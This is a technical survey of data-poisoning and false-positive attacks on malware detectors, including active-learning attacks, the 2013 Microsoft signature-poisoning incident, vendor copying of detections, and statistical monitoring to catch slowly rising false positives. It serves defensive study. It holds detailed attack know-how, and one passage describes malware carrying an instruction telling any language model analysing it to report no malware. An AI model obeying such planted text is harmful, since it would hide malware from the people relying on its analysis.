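*ADAPT* (2025) proposes a newer pseudo-labelling method for malware drift. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* focuses on AdvDA, which adapts a detector by aligning old and new data, and rates it the best option when labels are scarce. It notes that neither AdvDA nor the other continual-learning methods it reviews were designed with attackers in mind. Their published accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if someone deliberately supplied files to mislead them.

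### Files designed to be picked

Miller and colleagues raised the problem for active learning in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014). They argued that security systems need a constant supply of new labels to keep up with attackers, but that choosing files for labelling gives those attackers another process to manipulate. The paper discusses open problems and proposes a test system, but does not report measurements of an attack.

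Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, carried out such an attack on image classifiers. They added a faint pattern to ordinary pictures to make the model unsure of them and ask for human labels. People saw a normal picture of, say, a Rottweiler and labelled it correctly. After retraining, the model associated the pattern with Rottweilers and gave that label to other pictures carrying a stronger version of the pattern.

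The system chose pictures by margin, which is the model's confidence in its top answer minus its confidence in its second. A picture near the boundary between two answers has a small margin. This experiment is the clearest demonstration that an attacker can make inputs borderline to get them into training.

In the main experiments, on ImageNet, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time and needed fewer than 0.1% of the training images. Accuracy on normal pictures did not fall. Two rounds of 256 altered images worked better than one round of 512. On two smaller datasets, the attack succeeded 68% and 48% of the time on average.

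Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the labelling step on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that sends uncertain images to paid workers. They attacked only their own model. The workers gave 98.1% of the altered images the label the attack needed, and labelled 99.1% of the unaltered images correctly. The team did not retrain a model on these labels, but it had already simulated the effect of training on such images.

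SageMaker also keeps the images on which the model is confident, applies the model's own labels to them and includes them in the next round. A service can thus combine active learning with pseudo-labels, and an attacker whose samples fail to reach the human workers might still influence training through the automatic labels. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) presents a later attack on the selection step that also uses correct labels.

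This attack would be harder to carry out with programs. A worker can recognise a dog in seconds, while an analyst may have to run a file or read its code, and a change that makes the classifier uncertain about a program may also break the program. The attacker also sent the target model up to about 520,000 queries while designing the pattern, which a security company could notice. Finally, the hidden marker did not affect how the model classified normal pictures, whereas an attack on ordinary software would have to make the detector misclassify normal files.

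### Hidden markers and drift detectors

Yang and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested a similar attack on malware classifiers, using clean training files with a hidden marker. For the attack to succeed, the classifier had to label malware with the same marker as clean, and the drift detector, which picks out unusual files for analysts, had to leave it unflagged.

The experiments used two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE picks files that are far from the centres of both classes. Transcendent uses a file's distance from a boundary between the classes to measure how well the file fits its predicted class and how poorly it fits the other. Transcendent should therefore often pick files near the boundary, while CADE picks files unlike anything in its training set, whether or not they are near the boundary.

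The attacker knew 10% of the clean files and 10% of the malware in the original training set, and used them to build substitute models on which to design the marker. Every poisoned file kept its correct clean label. Yang and colleagues ran each attack 30 times and averaged the runs. They reported the results separately for two datasets:

- BODMAS contains Windows files. The initial training set had 4,741 malicious and 17,565 clean files, and the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features.
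- AndroZoo contains Android apps. The initial set had 4,542 malicious and 40,947 clean apps, and the attacker could add any of 16,978 features, up to a limit.

The attack seemed almost perfect against the classifier alone. On BODMAS, 100 poisoned files were enough to make the classifier label all the marked malware as clean when the attacker used the largest marker and an ordinary neural network as the substitute model.

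But the marker fooled the classifier even without poisoning. The next table compares results with and without poisoning for markers designed on that substitute model. The poisoned models' training data included 1,000 hostile files for BODMAS and 4,000 for AndroZoo.

| Dataset | Size of marker | Marked malware passed, no poisoning | Marked malware passed, with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | Smallest | 77.7% | 85.5% |
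| BODMAS | Largest | 100% | 100% |
| AndroZoo | Smallest | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| AndroZoo | Largest | 98.9% | 99.98% |

With the largest markers, poisoning added almost nothing to the success rate, which was already near its maximum. With the smallest, it added about 8 and 16 percentage points. For markers designed on a small autoencoder (a network that compresses files and then reconstructs them), the success rate on BODMAS was lower with poisoning (73.7%) than without it (78.5%). Most of the attack's success against the classifier therefore came from ordinary evasion.

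The results for both models together were more surprising, because adding more poisoned files could make the attack less successful when the drift detector relied on an autoencoder. This happened with both CADE and Transcendent. Yang and colleagues think the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another to reconstruct them. Room near the centre of the clean class is limited, so the autoencoder moves marked files outwards, where they look unusual and are more likely to reach an analyst.

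The measurements partly support this. With the smaller autoencoder on BODMAS and markers designed on a model of the same kind, the average distance of marked malware from the clean centre doubled from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With the larger autoencoder, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. Crowding therefore seems to occur mainly when a detector has too little capacity for its data, so a vendor could not count on it for protection.

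Several parts of this experiment are relevant to false positives. The attacker knew only a tenth of the training data, and analysts labelled every file correctly. A drift detector that selects files for an update can also concentrate unusual ones in it, whether they make the model stricter or more lenient. However, correctly labelled clean files make a classifier more lenient, so copying this attack unchanged would not produce false alarms and might prevent some.

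Reversing Yang and colleagues' hidden-marker attack would mean putting traits of clean software into malware and letting analysts label that malware correctly. The attacker cannot add a secret marker to other companies' programs, so the trait has to be something those programs already have, such as a common packer. The vendor's training set will usually contain clean-labelled examples with the same trait, which makes the attack harder. The original attack avoided this problem because no genuine file carried the hidden marker. Yang and colleagues also retrained only once, and their tables give success rates for marked malware but no false-positive rates.

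### Results over many months

Herzog and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a long-running attack with near-boundary files. From January 2022, the attacker added up to 100 pieces of code from clean apps to each malicious app. These additions were simulated as changes to the apps' features, based on earlier measurements of each piece's effect. The altered apps replaced the originals in monthly active learning, and the results cover 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024.

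In one version, the attacker stopped altering an app as soon as the current model classified it as clean. Such an app should usually land just on the clean side of the boundary, where active learning is likely to select it, and the simulated analyst then labels it malicious. The collection averaged about 4,700 apps a month, around a tenth of them malware, so there were typically more altered apps than the 400 available labels.

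The table shows F1 with and without the attack, and the share of detected malware that escaped after alteration. The last column is a rough calculation of what F1 would have been if escaped malware were the only change. If F is the original F1 as a fraction and a is the share that escaped, then

F1 from escapes alone = 2(1 − a) / (2/F − a)

| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, attacked | Detected malware that escaped | F1 from escapes alone |
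|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 38.1 | 7.2 | 82.9% | 7.7 |
| LightGBM | 38.1 | 9.1 | 80.7% | 8.7 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 7.5 | 79.6% | 9.2 |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 55.4% | 18.7 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 32.3 | 26.0% | 34.2 |
| Herzog and colleagues' most accurate network | 48.1 | 36.7 | 24.5% | 38.6 |

Malware that escaped detection accounts for nearly all of the damage. The remaining gap never exceeds 2 points, so there is no sign that two and a half years of correctly labelled, borderline malware sharply increased false positives.

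The false-positive rate could still have risen enough within that gap to matter to a vendor. If DRMD caught half the malware before the attack, its F1 implies a false-positive rate of about 8.3%, which would rise to about 9.7% if false alarms accounted for the whole gap. Better detection of malware before alteration could also have hidden some additional false alarms. Herzog and colleagues don't report false-positive rates for the attacked detectors, and a model that already flags one clean app in twelve does not represent a commercial product well.

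Learning from the altered malware also helped the defender. When Herzog and colleagues kept it out of training, the same attack defeated every detector in the table at least 96% of the time. The two that improved most, DRMD and the team's own network, also gave the most weight to recent files. DRMD trained on the newest 5,000 labels, and the team's network was updated each month using only the 400 new ones. DeepDrebin, which retrained on all its labels, improved less. The weight given to recent files probably explains some of this difference, though the models also differ in other ways. If so, an attacker's files would have the most influence on the detectors that adapt fastest to disguised malware, as Kloft and Laskov's analysis of discarded data would predict.

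In another version, the attacker kept adding code until the model was so confident the file was clean that the file was not sent for labeling. Chen and colleagues' method did worse in this version, with an F1 of 2.8, while DRMD did slightly better, with 34.1. An attacker who wants malware to pass may therefore prefer to avoid the boundary, but one who wants false positives may prefer files near it, because those files can do harm only after analysts find them and label them malicious.

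Herzog and colleagues also built MalSets, a detector in which adding features to an app can never lower the app's score. None of the attacks got altered malware past it. They point out that this design does not prevent poisoning, and it might even make false positives harder to correct. If hostile files cause such a model to treat a common trait as malicious, evidence that an ordinary app with that trait is clean cannot lower its score.

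Active learning can also repair a poisoned model, a possibility that *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) mentions alongside the risk. In *RPAL*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023) measured how long the repair takes. They flipped some labels in a training set of Android apps from 2014, then updated the model each month through 2015 and 2016 with correct labels for the apps with the least certain predictions. They counted the model as recovered in the first month that its F1 came within 0.02 of an unpoisoned model's F1. These are the results for Drebin's features.

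| New apps labelled each month | 2% of labels flipped | 4% | 8% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 months | 16 months | 21 months | Over 24 months |
| 4% | 8 months | 12 months | 19 months | Over 24 months |
| 8% | 7 months | 8 months | 14 months | Over 24 months |
| 16% | 4 months | 10 months | 14 months | 19 months |

Recovery did not always last. For instance, with 8% of labels flipped and 4% of new apps labelled, the model was within the margin in only a third of the months after it first reached it.

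*The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from a longer test that followed three kinds of classifier from 2015 to 2018. With a looser margin of 0.05, the models took nine months on average to recover and then stayed within the margin 70% of the time.

These experiments are unusually relevant because they followed an availability attack over years, but they added poison only at the start. All later labels were correct and diluted it. An attacker who kept submitting files would add poison while the vendor was trying to recover, and would also slow the recovery if those files took up much of the labelling budget. The experiments measured F1, so they do not show whether false positives fell at the same pace as missed malware. McFadden and colleagues list time-aware poisoning as an open question.

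An experiment on images suggests that the damage can be sudden. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Realtime Data* (2021) describes a model that learns continuously from a stream of data. The attacker first prepares the model over a series of updates, and one more update then cuts its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. A malware vendor that tests each model before release would probably catch a drop that large. A rise in false positives of a few hundredths of a percentage point per release would be much harder to see, and none of these experiments measured false positives finely enough to detect it.

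## False-positive attacks on antivirus companies in practice

Outsiders have made commercial antivirus products flag harmless software. The clearest case was at Microsoft in 2013. That attack took about a day to work and exploited automated signature generation, not classifier retraining. Academic researchers had described the idea seven years earlier.

### The allergy attack

Automatic signature generators were an early defence against worms, malicious programs that spread between computers faster than people can respond. A generator collects suspicious connections from the traffic entering a network, finds byte sequences that recur in them, and blocks any traffic containing those sequences. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker could make a generator block ordinary requests by including pieces of those requests in suspicious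 traffic.

In their full paper, published in *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (Zamboni and Kruegel, eds., 2006), Chung and Mok tested the attack on a signature generator called Autograph. Autograph treated a computer that made many failed connection attempts as a likely source of worms, and drew signatures from whatever that computer sent next. Chung and Mok tried to block requests for three web pages. To make this harder, they first barred Autograph from using any piece of content it normally cut from requests for those pages or five related ones. In every configuration where the attacker's fragments were long enough to form a signature, at least 8 of 10 rounds still produced one that would block the target. Many of the signatures would have blocked all web requests from Internet Explorer. The test used recorded attack traffic with no other suspicious connections mixed in, so a live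 network might have been a harder target.

Chung and Mok attribute the weakness to signature generators that ignore what the matched bytes do. A sequence can recur in suspicious traffic without contributing to an attack.

Checking each new signature against a sample of normal traffic does not stop an attacker who targets pages that do not exist yet, such as a news page whose address will contain next week's date, because nothing in the sample will match. In a later paper, Chung and Mok argue that such checks cannot stop more advanced allergy attacks as long as normal traffic has certain common characteristics. A vendor's trusted clean set has a similar gap, since it cannot include an installer that a developer will release next month.

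### Microsoft in 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a utility called File Scout. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), a conference abstract by two Microsoft employees, reports that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the detections and released fixes within eight hours. It investigated and found that somebody had poisoned its automated systems one day before the error with hundreds of crafted clean files.

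The slides for Batchelder and Jia's 2013 talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe how the attack worked. Each crafted file was a legitimate program with fragments of antivirus signatures inserted into a part that holds data such as icons. The sender uploaded the files anonymously to VirusTotal, which passed them on to security companies. Microsoft's automation classified them as disguised malware and generated a signature for them. That signature matched the program's own clean code instead of the inserted fragments, so it also matched the genuine program on customers' machines. A copied signature caused a false positive at a partner company too.

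Chung and Mok had identified the same weakness. There was reason to treat the file as suspicious, but the automated system built the signature from the wrong part of it.

Batchelder and Jia count about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April, or roughly eight a day. Nobody had seen them in use outside the submissions. Eight a day was far too few to stand out, given that Panda Security, another antivirus company, wrote in 2010 of tens of thousands of new malware variants a day.

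A second wave, of about 2,000 junk files, began on 29 April and was still going on when Batchelder and Jia gave their talk in October. Some files contained signature fragments meant to trigger detections by vendors that others trusted. Others exploited a type of Microsoft signature that identified a file by a short checksum. Two different files can share a checksum, so a signature written for a junk file might also match a harmless program. One junk file did share its signature with VisualBoyAdvance, a legitimate program, and Batchelder and Jia call this an "almost" false positive. They don't report any harm to customers from this wave.

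They assumed that the sender was looking for weaknesses, first in the automation and then in the signatures. Their timeline ends with a prediction that the attacker would alter real malware so that its signature also matched a chosen company's software. They also say that Microsoft changed how it generated signatures and accepted samples.

Other companies had similar trouble. Reuters reported in August 2015 that Avast had found a wide range of doctored network drivers, duplicated for different language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer described waves of bad samples that arrived about four times a year for roughly four years, until early 2013. Kaspersky Lab told Reuters that in November 2012 an unknown party had manipulated it into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. These accounts come from the companies themselves and include far less technical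 detail than Microsoft's.

### How one company's mistake spreads

In both waves that Microsoft described, many vendors shared the crafted files with each other and added their own signatures for them. Two of the files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. A product that correctly ignored them could have looked worse than one that flagged them.

For years, tests of this kind had been encouraging vendors to copy each other. Kaspersky Lab argued in *On the way to better testing*, a post on its Securelist research blog, that a laboratory scanning hundreds of thousands of files cannot check them all by hand, so it may classify those it doesn't check partly by how many products flag them. This penalises any vendor that disagrees with the majority, even when the majority is wrong.

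Several companies set out to demonstrate the copying, and Panda demonstrated it by accident. Panda had published a harmless file that its servers flagged on purpose, so that customers could check their connection to them. Boris Sharov, the chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky Lab, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and stated openly that they were clean.

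| Test | Harmless files | First detection | Later detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| German computer magazine, 2009 | 1 | Kaspersky Lab, at the magazine's request | More than 20 scanners some months later |
| Kaspersky Lab, 2010 | 20 | Kaspersky Lab, on purpose, for 10 of the files | Up to 14 other companies within ten days, for those 10 files |
| Panda, 2010 | 1 | Panda, on purpose | 23 more engines in about two months |
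| Dr.Web, 2012 or earlier | 2 | Seven products, without any false report from Dr.Web | About half of all products a week later |

Ten of the files in the Kaspersky Lab test had no false detection, so they could have served as controls. But the company did not publish how other products treated those ten, so it is hard to tell how many of the other products' detections were copies. The company acknowledged that some probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules that flag suspicious traits without matching known malware.

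Panda's accident is better evidence of copying, because the engines made the same specific mistake. Kaspersky Lab's engine identified the file as Bredolab, an unrelated backdoor. Fifteen of the 23 engines that Panda listed, including Kaspersky Lab's, used that name or a variant of it. A few of the engines belonged to the same company, so there were fewer independent errors than engines. Kaspersky Lab, which had complained about copying, was the source of the wrong name that others repeated in this case. It later withdrew the detection.

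Dr.Web's test is closest to an attack by an outsider, because it began without a false report from a trusted vendor. Small changes to clean files made seven products flag them as malicious, and others followed. However, the account relies on Sharov's memory of events more than three years earlier, and he did not name the products or describe the changes.

The vendors largely agreed there was a problem. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky Lab and David Harley of its competitor ESET wrote that false positives spreading between vendors could seriously bias comparative tests. They blamed the misuse of multiple scanners, not VirusTotal itself.

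This copying weakens any rule that labels a file by counting detections. If 14 other vendors copy one vendor's error, a cut-off of five or ten detections adds little protection. In 2015, security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies trusted each other's verdicts less. But in more recent experiments, researchers such as Lan and colleagues still obtained enough detections to get clean files labelled malicious.

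### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

Nobody has publicly established who sent the files to Microsoft. In its 2015 report, Reuters quoted two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab who said that for more than ten years the company had secretly tricked rivals into flagging good files, and that the attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They also said that the co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller competitors that he thought were copying his technology. Researchers at the company supposedly spent weeks or months at a time studying competitors' software for the attacks.

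Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the allegation completely and called the sources disgruntled. It said that its 2010 test was a single public experiment with harmless files, and that it had itself suffered from the bad uploads in 2012. It also said that leading antivirus vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013, exchanged information about the incidents and tried to work out the motive. The company said it was still unclear who was responsible.

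The evidence against Kaspersky Lab is thin. The two former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. The method they described, inserting bad code into common software and sending it anonymously to VirusTotal, matches what happened to Microsoft. But Microsoft had presented that method at a conference nearly two years earlier, so someone could have described it correctly without having taken part.

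The evidence in Kaspersky Lab's favour is also inconclusive. The company's public test shows that it understood how false detections spread, which is consistent with both accounts. Sharov, who had no obvious reason to protect a competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity that it was not clear to him that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone, and he questioned the timing of the report as relations between the United States and Russia worsened. A commentator in ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* also doubted the story but accepted that there was no proof either way. Avast's chief operating officer had earlier suspected well-equipped malware writers of targeting the industry for fun.

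Batchelder told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because he thought it more important to fix systems that relied on trust. That was a reasonable priority for Microsoft, but it left the best-documented attack without a known culprit or a confirmed motive.

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

A case from 2020 is more directly about training data. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers found that the sender had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants. Some variants could not run but still received the family's label.

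The case's list of steps, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, contains stronger claims. According to one step, most of the variants would not run, several vendors classified them as the ransomware anyway, and the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to recognise the family.

The files plausibly entered training sets, but the record includes no measurements of any model before and after they were added, and no references that a reader could check. The direction of any effect is also uncertain, because the variants came from real ransomware. Training on them would raise the scores of ordinary software only if the rewriting had given them traits that ordinary software shares. The record contains no sign that any clean program was flagged. The case is therefore evidence that an outsider can put mass-produced files into shared collections with a predictable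 label, but not that doing so causes false positives.

ATLAS also records a newer attempt to influence malware detection, from June 2025, but its aim was evasion. Check Point Research found prototype malware containing an instruction for any language model analysing it to report no malware. The instruction did not work on the models that Check Point tested.

### Why the Microsoft case is only partial evidence

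The Microsoft case shows that someone without access to a company's systems can get files collected, have them labelled malicious and cause false positives for real customers. Laboratory experiments usually assume the attacker can do the first two. But a hostile file affects signatures and statistical classifiers very differently.

A single file can produce a signature, which then flags every file it matches. Microsoft's automation could therefore act on the crafted files without balancing them against millions of others. In a classifier's training set, 300 files would probably be too few to shift the boundary for ordinary software in general. They could still affect a few chosen programs, as in the Bi-Iocane experiment, although its training set was much smaller than EMBER2024's. The Microsoft case is therefore better evidence for attacks on particular programs than for a general loss of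 accuracy.

The crafted files were probably not near the boundary either. The attacker filled them with patterns that antivirus engines already recognised, to make them look clearly malicious to the labelling systems. An attack with borderline files needs much finer control over each file's score and label.

The gradual attack assumes a patient attacker, and the incidents make that assumption more believable. The submissions to Microsoft had gone on for nearly seven months by the October talk and had changed in design. The waves at AVG, which may have had a different source, lasted for years. But the sender adapted to weaknesses in how companies handled files, and there is no sign that a poisoned model made each new wave more effective than the last.

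### Why a slow attack might stay hidden

Microsoft noticed its false positives because they affected popular software all at once. According to Reuters, many customers called to complain about the printer software, and Batchelder needed about six hours to find the cause. He could compare the printer's code with a file Microsoft had already ruled malicious, and the resemblance explained the error.

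A slow attack would leave an investigator much less evidence. If it caused false positives in 2,000 little-known programs with 50 users each, it would affect 100,000 people, but no program could draw more than 50 complaints. The investigator would also have no faulty signature to trace back to a particular submission. A retrained classifier combines the influence of many files, so an investigator might find that an installer's score had risen without being able to identify the files responsible or rule out ordinary drift as the cause.

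Microsoft had trouble finding further attacks even when it knew what to look for. Batchelder and Jia describe searching the previous three months for false positives that an attacker might have caused while testing a weakness in one type of signature. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They also looked for false reports in the data that customers' machines send back, concentrating on machines that connected through the anonymising network Tor, and found none. These results could mean that there were no further attacks or that the attacks looked like ordinary errors. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from such campaigns is hard to assess, because antivirus software produces false positives for many reasons and companies often catch an incident after it has affected only a few customers.

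A vendor that suspected a slow attack would have little reason to announce it. False positives are embarrassing, and Batchelder and Jia list damage to finances and reputation among the risks. An announcement could also show the attacker which submissions had worked, and the vendor might be unable to prove that an attack had happened. Even the more obvious incidents were slow to become public. Microsoft gave its detailed account about seven months after the printer incident, and the vendors discussed the wider campaign in a private meeting. AVG's former technology chief described its waves of bad samples to Reuters more than two years after the last one. The lack of a confirmed public case is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried to degrade a classifier gradually.

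## How monitoring can reveal rising false positives, and what it misses

A slow attack may never produce the flood of complaints that alerted Microsoft, so a vendor has to look for rising false positives itself. The obvious method is to run each new model on files known to be harmless and count how many it flags. This works well when both the increase and the test set are large. To find small increases, or false positives on unusual software, a vendor also needs to compare model versions and collect data from customers' machines.

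### Counting false positives on a trusted clean set

The vendor should measure false positives on a second trusted clean set, kept out of both training and threshold-setting. If it instead uses the files that set the threshold, and always places the threshold so that 0.1% of them lie above it, the measured rate will be 0.1% for every model, however much damage poisoning has done.

Random variation limits what a count of false positives can show. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags an average of 10 files in a test of 10,000 clean ones. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so the count will usually be between about 7 and 13. If the vendor sets an alarm at 20 false positives, a model whose rate hasn't risen will trigger it by chance in about one test in 290. But if the rate doubles, the average count is only 20, and the alarm goes off in just 53%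 of tests.

A test of 100,000 files produces 100 false positives on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the false positive rate doubles, the count rises by about 100, or ten standard deviations, which is easy to detect. The last four columns of the table show the chance that one test triggers an alarm set about three standard deviations above the usual count.

| Clean files tested | Usual count | Alarm set at | Rate up 5% | Rate up 20% | Rate up 50% | Rate doubled |
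|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.6% | 2% | 12% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 130 | 1% | 19% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,095 | 9% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the model's errors on different files are independent. Software collections often contain many versions of one program, and a model tends to give them all the same verdict. If the 10,000 files were 1,000 programs in ten nearly identical versions each, a healthy model would trigger the alarm at 20 in about a quarter of tests.

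The actual false-positive rate also varies from month to month without any attack. Canale trained a decision-tree model on three months of files from BODMAS, set its threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate, and tested it on later months. The rate was 0.35% in January 2020 and 0.62% in February, but only 0.05% in May. A second model, retrained every month, had a rate of 0.34% in January and 0.03% in February.

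Some of this variation is probably chance. Yang and colleagues at the University of Toronto list only 3,718 clean BODMAS files for November 2019, so that month's rate of 0.05% represents about two files. But if January and February had similar numbers of clean files, chance alone would rarely produce rates as high as those months had. A vendor whose false-positive rate doubles for a month therefore has reason to investigate, but little evidence of an attack.

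### Why a slow rise passes every check

An attack that raises false positives by 5% with each release could more than double the rate in 15 releases without any release looking much worse than the one before. On 100,000 clean files, the first release would raise the expected count from 100 to 105. When two versions are tested on separate samples of this size, the difference between their counts has a standard deviation of about 14, so nobody would notice an increase of 5. After 15 releases, the expected count would be 208.

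The vendor can catch rising false positives by comparing each release with a frozen reference, an old model kept unchanged along with its test results. With the original count of 100 false positives as the baseline, the expected count passes the alarm level of 130 at the sixth release. The reference must predate the attack, or it will already include some of the damage.

A frozen model used as a reference also ages, which can hide harm to the retrained model. In Canale's February data, the frozen model flagged 0.62% of clean files and the retrained one flagged 0.03%. The retrained model's rate could have risen tenfold and still been lower than the frozen model's. The vendor should therefore also run both models on a fixed set of old clean files, where any change in the results must come from the model or its threshold. But results on old files don't measure how the model treats new software,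 so the vendor needs both comparisons.

Researchers in other fields have used fixed baselines to detect slow change. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests anomaly detectors that compare current prediction errors with those recorded before the drift began. One of them raises an alarm only after a chosen number of high readings in a row, because reacting to every high reading causes many false alarms. A malware vendor could similarly wait for two consecutive releases with counts of at least 120. A healthy model would reach 120 about 3% of the time, but twice in a row less than 0.1% of the time if each test used fresh files. Waiting for the second release would delay the alarm by one release.

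*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes attempts to gradually poison an industrial anomaly detector until it accepted abnormal signals. In tests on artificial signals, the attacker could not make the detector accept larger attacks without triggering an alert, either on the poisoned data or on a clean validation sample, but smaller attacks succeeded. This supports keeping a clean sample for testing, but it does not show how small a change in a malware classifier would escape notice.

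### Comparing verdicts on the same files

Two models can flag the same number of clean files without flagging the same ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from a correct verdict to a wrong one a negative flip, and the reverse a positive flip. On a fixed set of clean files,

change in false positives = negative flips − positive flips.

If an update stops flagging 30 popular programs and starts flagging 30 in-house tools, the false positive total doesn't change, even though the update now affects the owners of the in-house tools.

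Comparing individual verdicts also makes a small increase easier to detect. After four releases of the slow attack, the expected number of false positives has risen from 100 to about 122. If the two counts come from separate samples of files, the difference of 22 is only about 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose the vendor instead runs the frozen and current models on the same files and finds 32 negative flips and 10 positive ones. The net increase is still 22, but only the 42 changed verdicts contribute to its uncertainty. The standard deviation is the square root of 42, or about 6.5, so the increase is about 3.4 standard deviations.

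How much this helps depends on how often verdicts change for ordinary reasons. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated neural networks on successive three-month batches of apps, with no attacker involved. After each update, they re-tested the model on that batch and all earlier ones. Without measures to prevent such changes, an average of 0.07% to 0.49% of clean apps went from accepted to flagged per update, depending on the dataset and training method. In a set of 100,000 clean files, that would be 70 to 490 new false positives, many of them offset by clean files that stopped being flagged. A net increase of 5 would be very hard to find among so many changes.

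Updates that used all the data collected so far caused fewer of these flips than updates that used only the newest batch. The rates were 0.23% against 0.48% on one dataset, and 0.07% against 0.27% on the other. Vendors that save time by training only on new files may therefore find an attack harder to spot. Ghiani and colleagues' detectors made more errors than would be acceptable in a commercial product. On one of the two datasets, their precision and recall imply false-positive rates above 1%, so a product with a rate of 0.1% would probably have fewer flips.

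A list of flipped files gives analysts a starting point that a total does not. If 25 of the 32 newly flagged programs use the same packer, analysts can examine recent training files that share it. The vendor might also block the release in the meantime.

### Scores that move before verdicts do

Monitoring scores can reveal a problem earlier than monitoring verdicts, because a clean file's score can rise a long way before it crosses the threshold. In the one-dimensional example, clean scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 3.09 gave a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If retraining raises every clean score by 0.05, the expected number of false positives among 10,000 files rises from 10 to about 12, which the vendor could not distinguish from chance. But the average score of 10,000 files has a standard error of 0.01, so an increase of 0.05 would be obvious.

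Retraining can also change the scale of the scores. If every score and the threshold rise together, no verdict changes. A file's distance from the current threshold, relative to the spread of scores, or its rank among other clean files is therefore more useful to track than its raw score.

Averages are less useful when the harm is limited to a few files. Suppose the scores of 20 of the 10,000 files rise from 1.5 to 3.5 and the rest don't change. The average rises by 0.004, less than half its standard error, but false positives triple from 10 to 30. A vendor would miss this by tracking only the average but would find it by checking the files whose scores rose most.

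The usual summaries of a detector's performance have the same problem. One is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If another 100 of 100,000 clean files began to score above all the malware, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would double, but AUC would fall by at most 0.001. In Canale's test, AUC never fell below 0.9986, even in the month when the false-positive rate was six times its target. F1 can also barely change when chosen programs are harmed. Yang and colleagues found that Bi-Iocane lowered it by at most 0.15 points on average.

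Breaking the results down by type of software makes it easier to see a rise in false positives confined to a few types. Suppose a set of 100,000 clean files is divided into 2,000 groups of 50 by packer, development tool or purpose. If the false-positive rate in one group rises from 0.1% to 10%, the expected number of false positives across the whole set rises by only about 5, which is well within normal variation. Within that group, though, the expected number rises from 0.05 to 5.

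With so many groups, some will have extra false positives by luck. If the vendor investigates every group with two or more, it will have about two groups to check per release even when nothing is wrong. If it waits for three, it will investigate a healthy model only about once in 24 releases, and still has an 89% chance of catching the damaged group in a single test. Files in a group resemble each other and may become false positives together, so accidental clusters would be more common than this calculation suggests.

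### Software that the clean set lacks

A trusted clean set can reveal rising false positives only for the software it contains or similar software. When Canale tested MalConv with a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 0.09% of clean programs built with development tools found in its training data, but 29.9% of those built with other tools. A vendor whose clean set contained only the first kind would have missed the higher rate. Canale had not poisoned the model, so the gap arose without an attacker.

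Data from customers' machines can fill some of this gap, because it comes from the software people actually run. In Canale's simulated company, employees ran 300 new harmless programs a day. The static classifier raised 1.6 false alarms a day when those programs came from familiar tools and 57 when they came from unfamiliar ones. Canale recommends monitoring both AUC and the alert rate, which is the share of files the classifier flags at its threshold.

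A vendor can check the alert rate within hours of a release because it doesn't require labels. But the alert rate counts false alarms and correct detections together. In the earlier example of one million clean files and 1,000 malicious ones, doubling the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the number of alerts from 1,950 to 2,950. A malware outbreak that roughly doubled the number of malicious files would produce the same increase.

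Appeals, in which users ask the vendor to reconsider a detection, can help tell the two apart. In the earlier example, an attack blocks 2,000 little-known programs with 50 users each. If one affected user in 200 appeals, about 78% of the programs will get no appeals, and hardly any will get more than one or two. The vendor will still receive about 500 appeals in total. Pooling them by packer or development tool might reveal a pattern that support staff would miss when handling each case separately. Quarantine reports, which the product sends automatically when it isolates a file, do not depend on users complaining.

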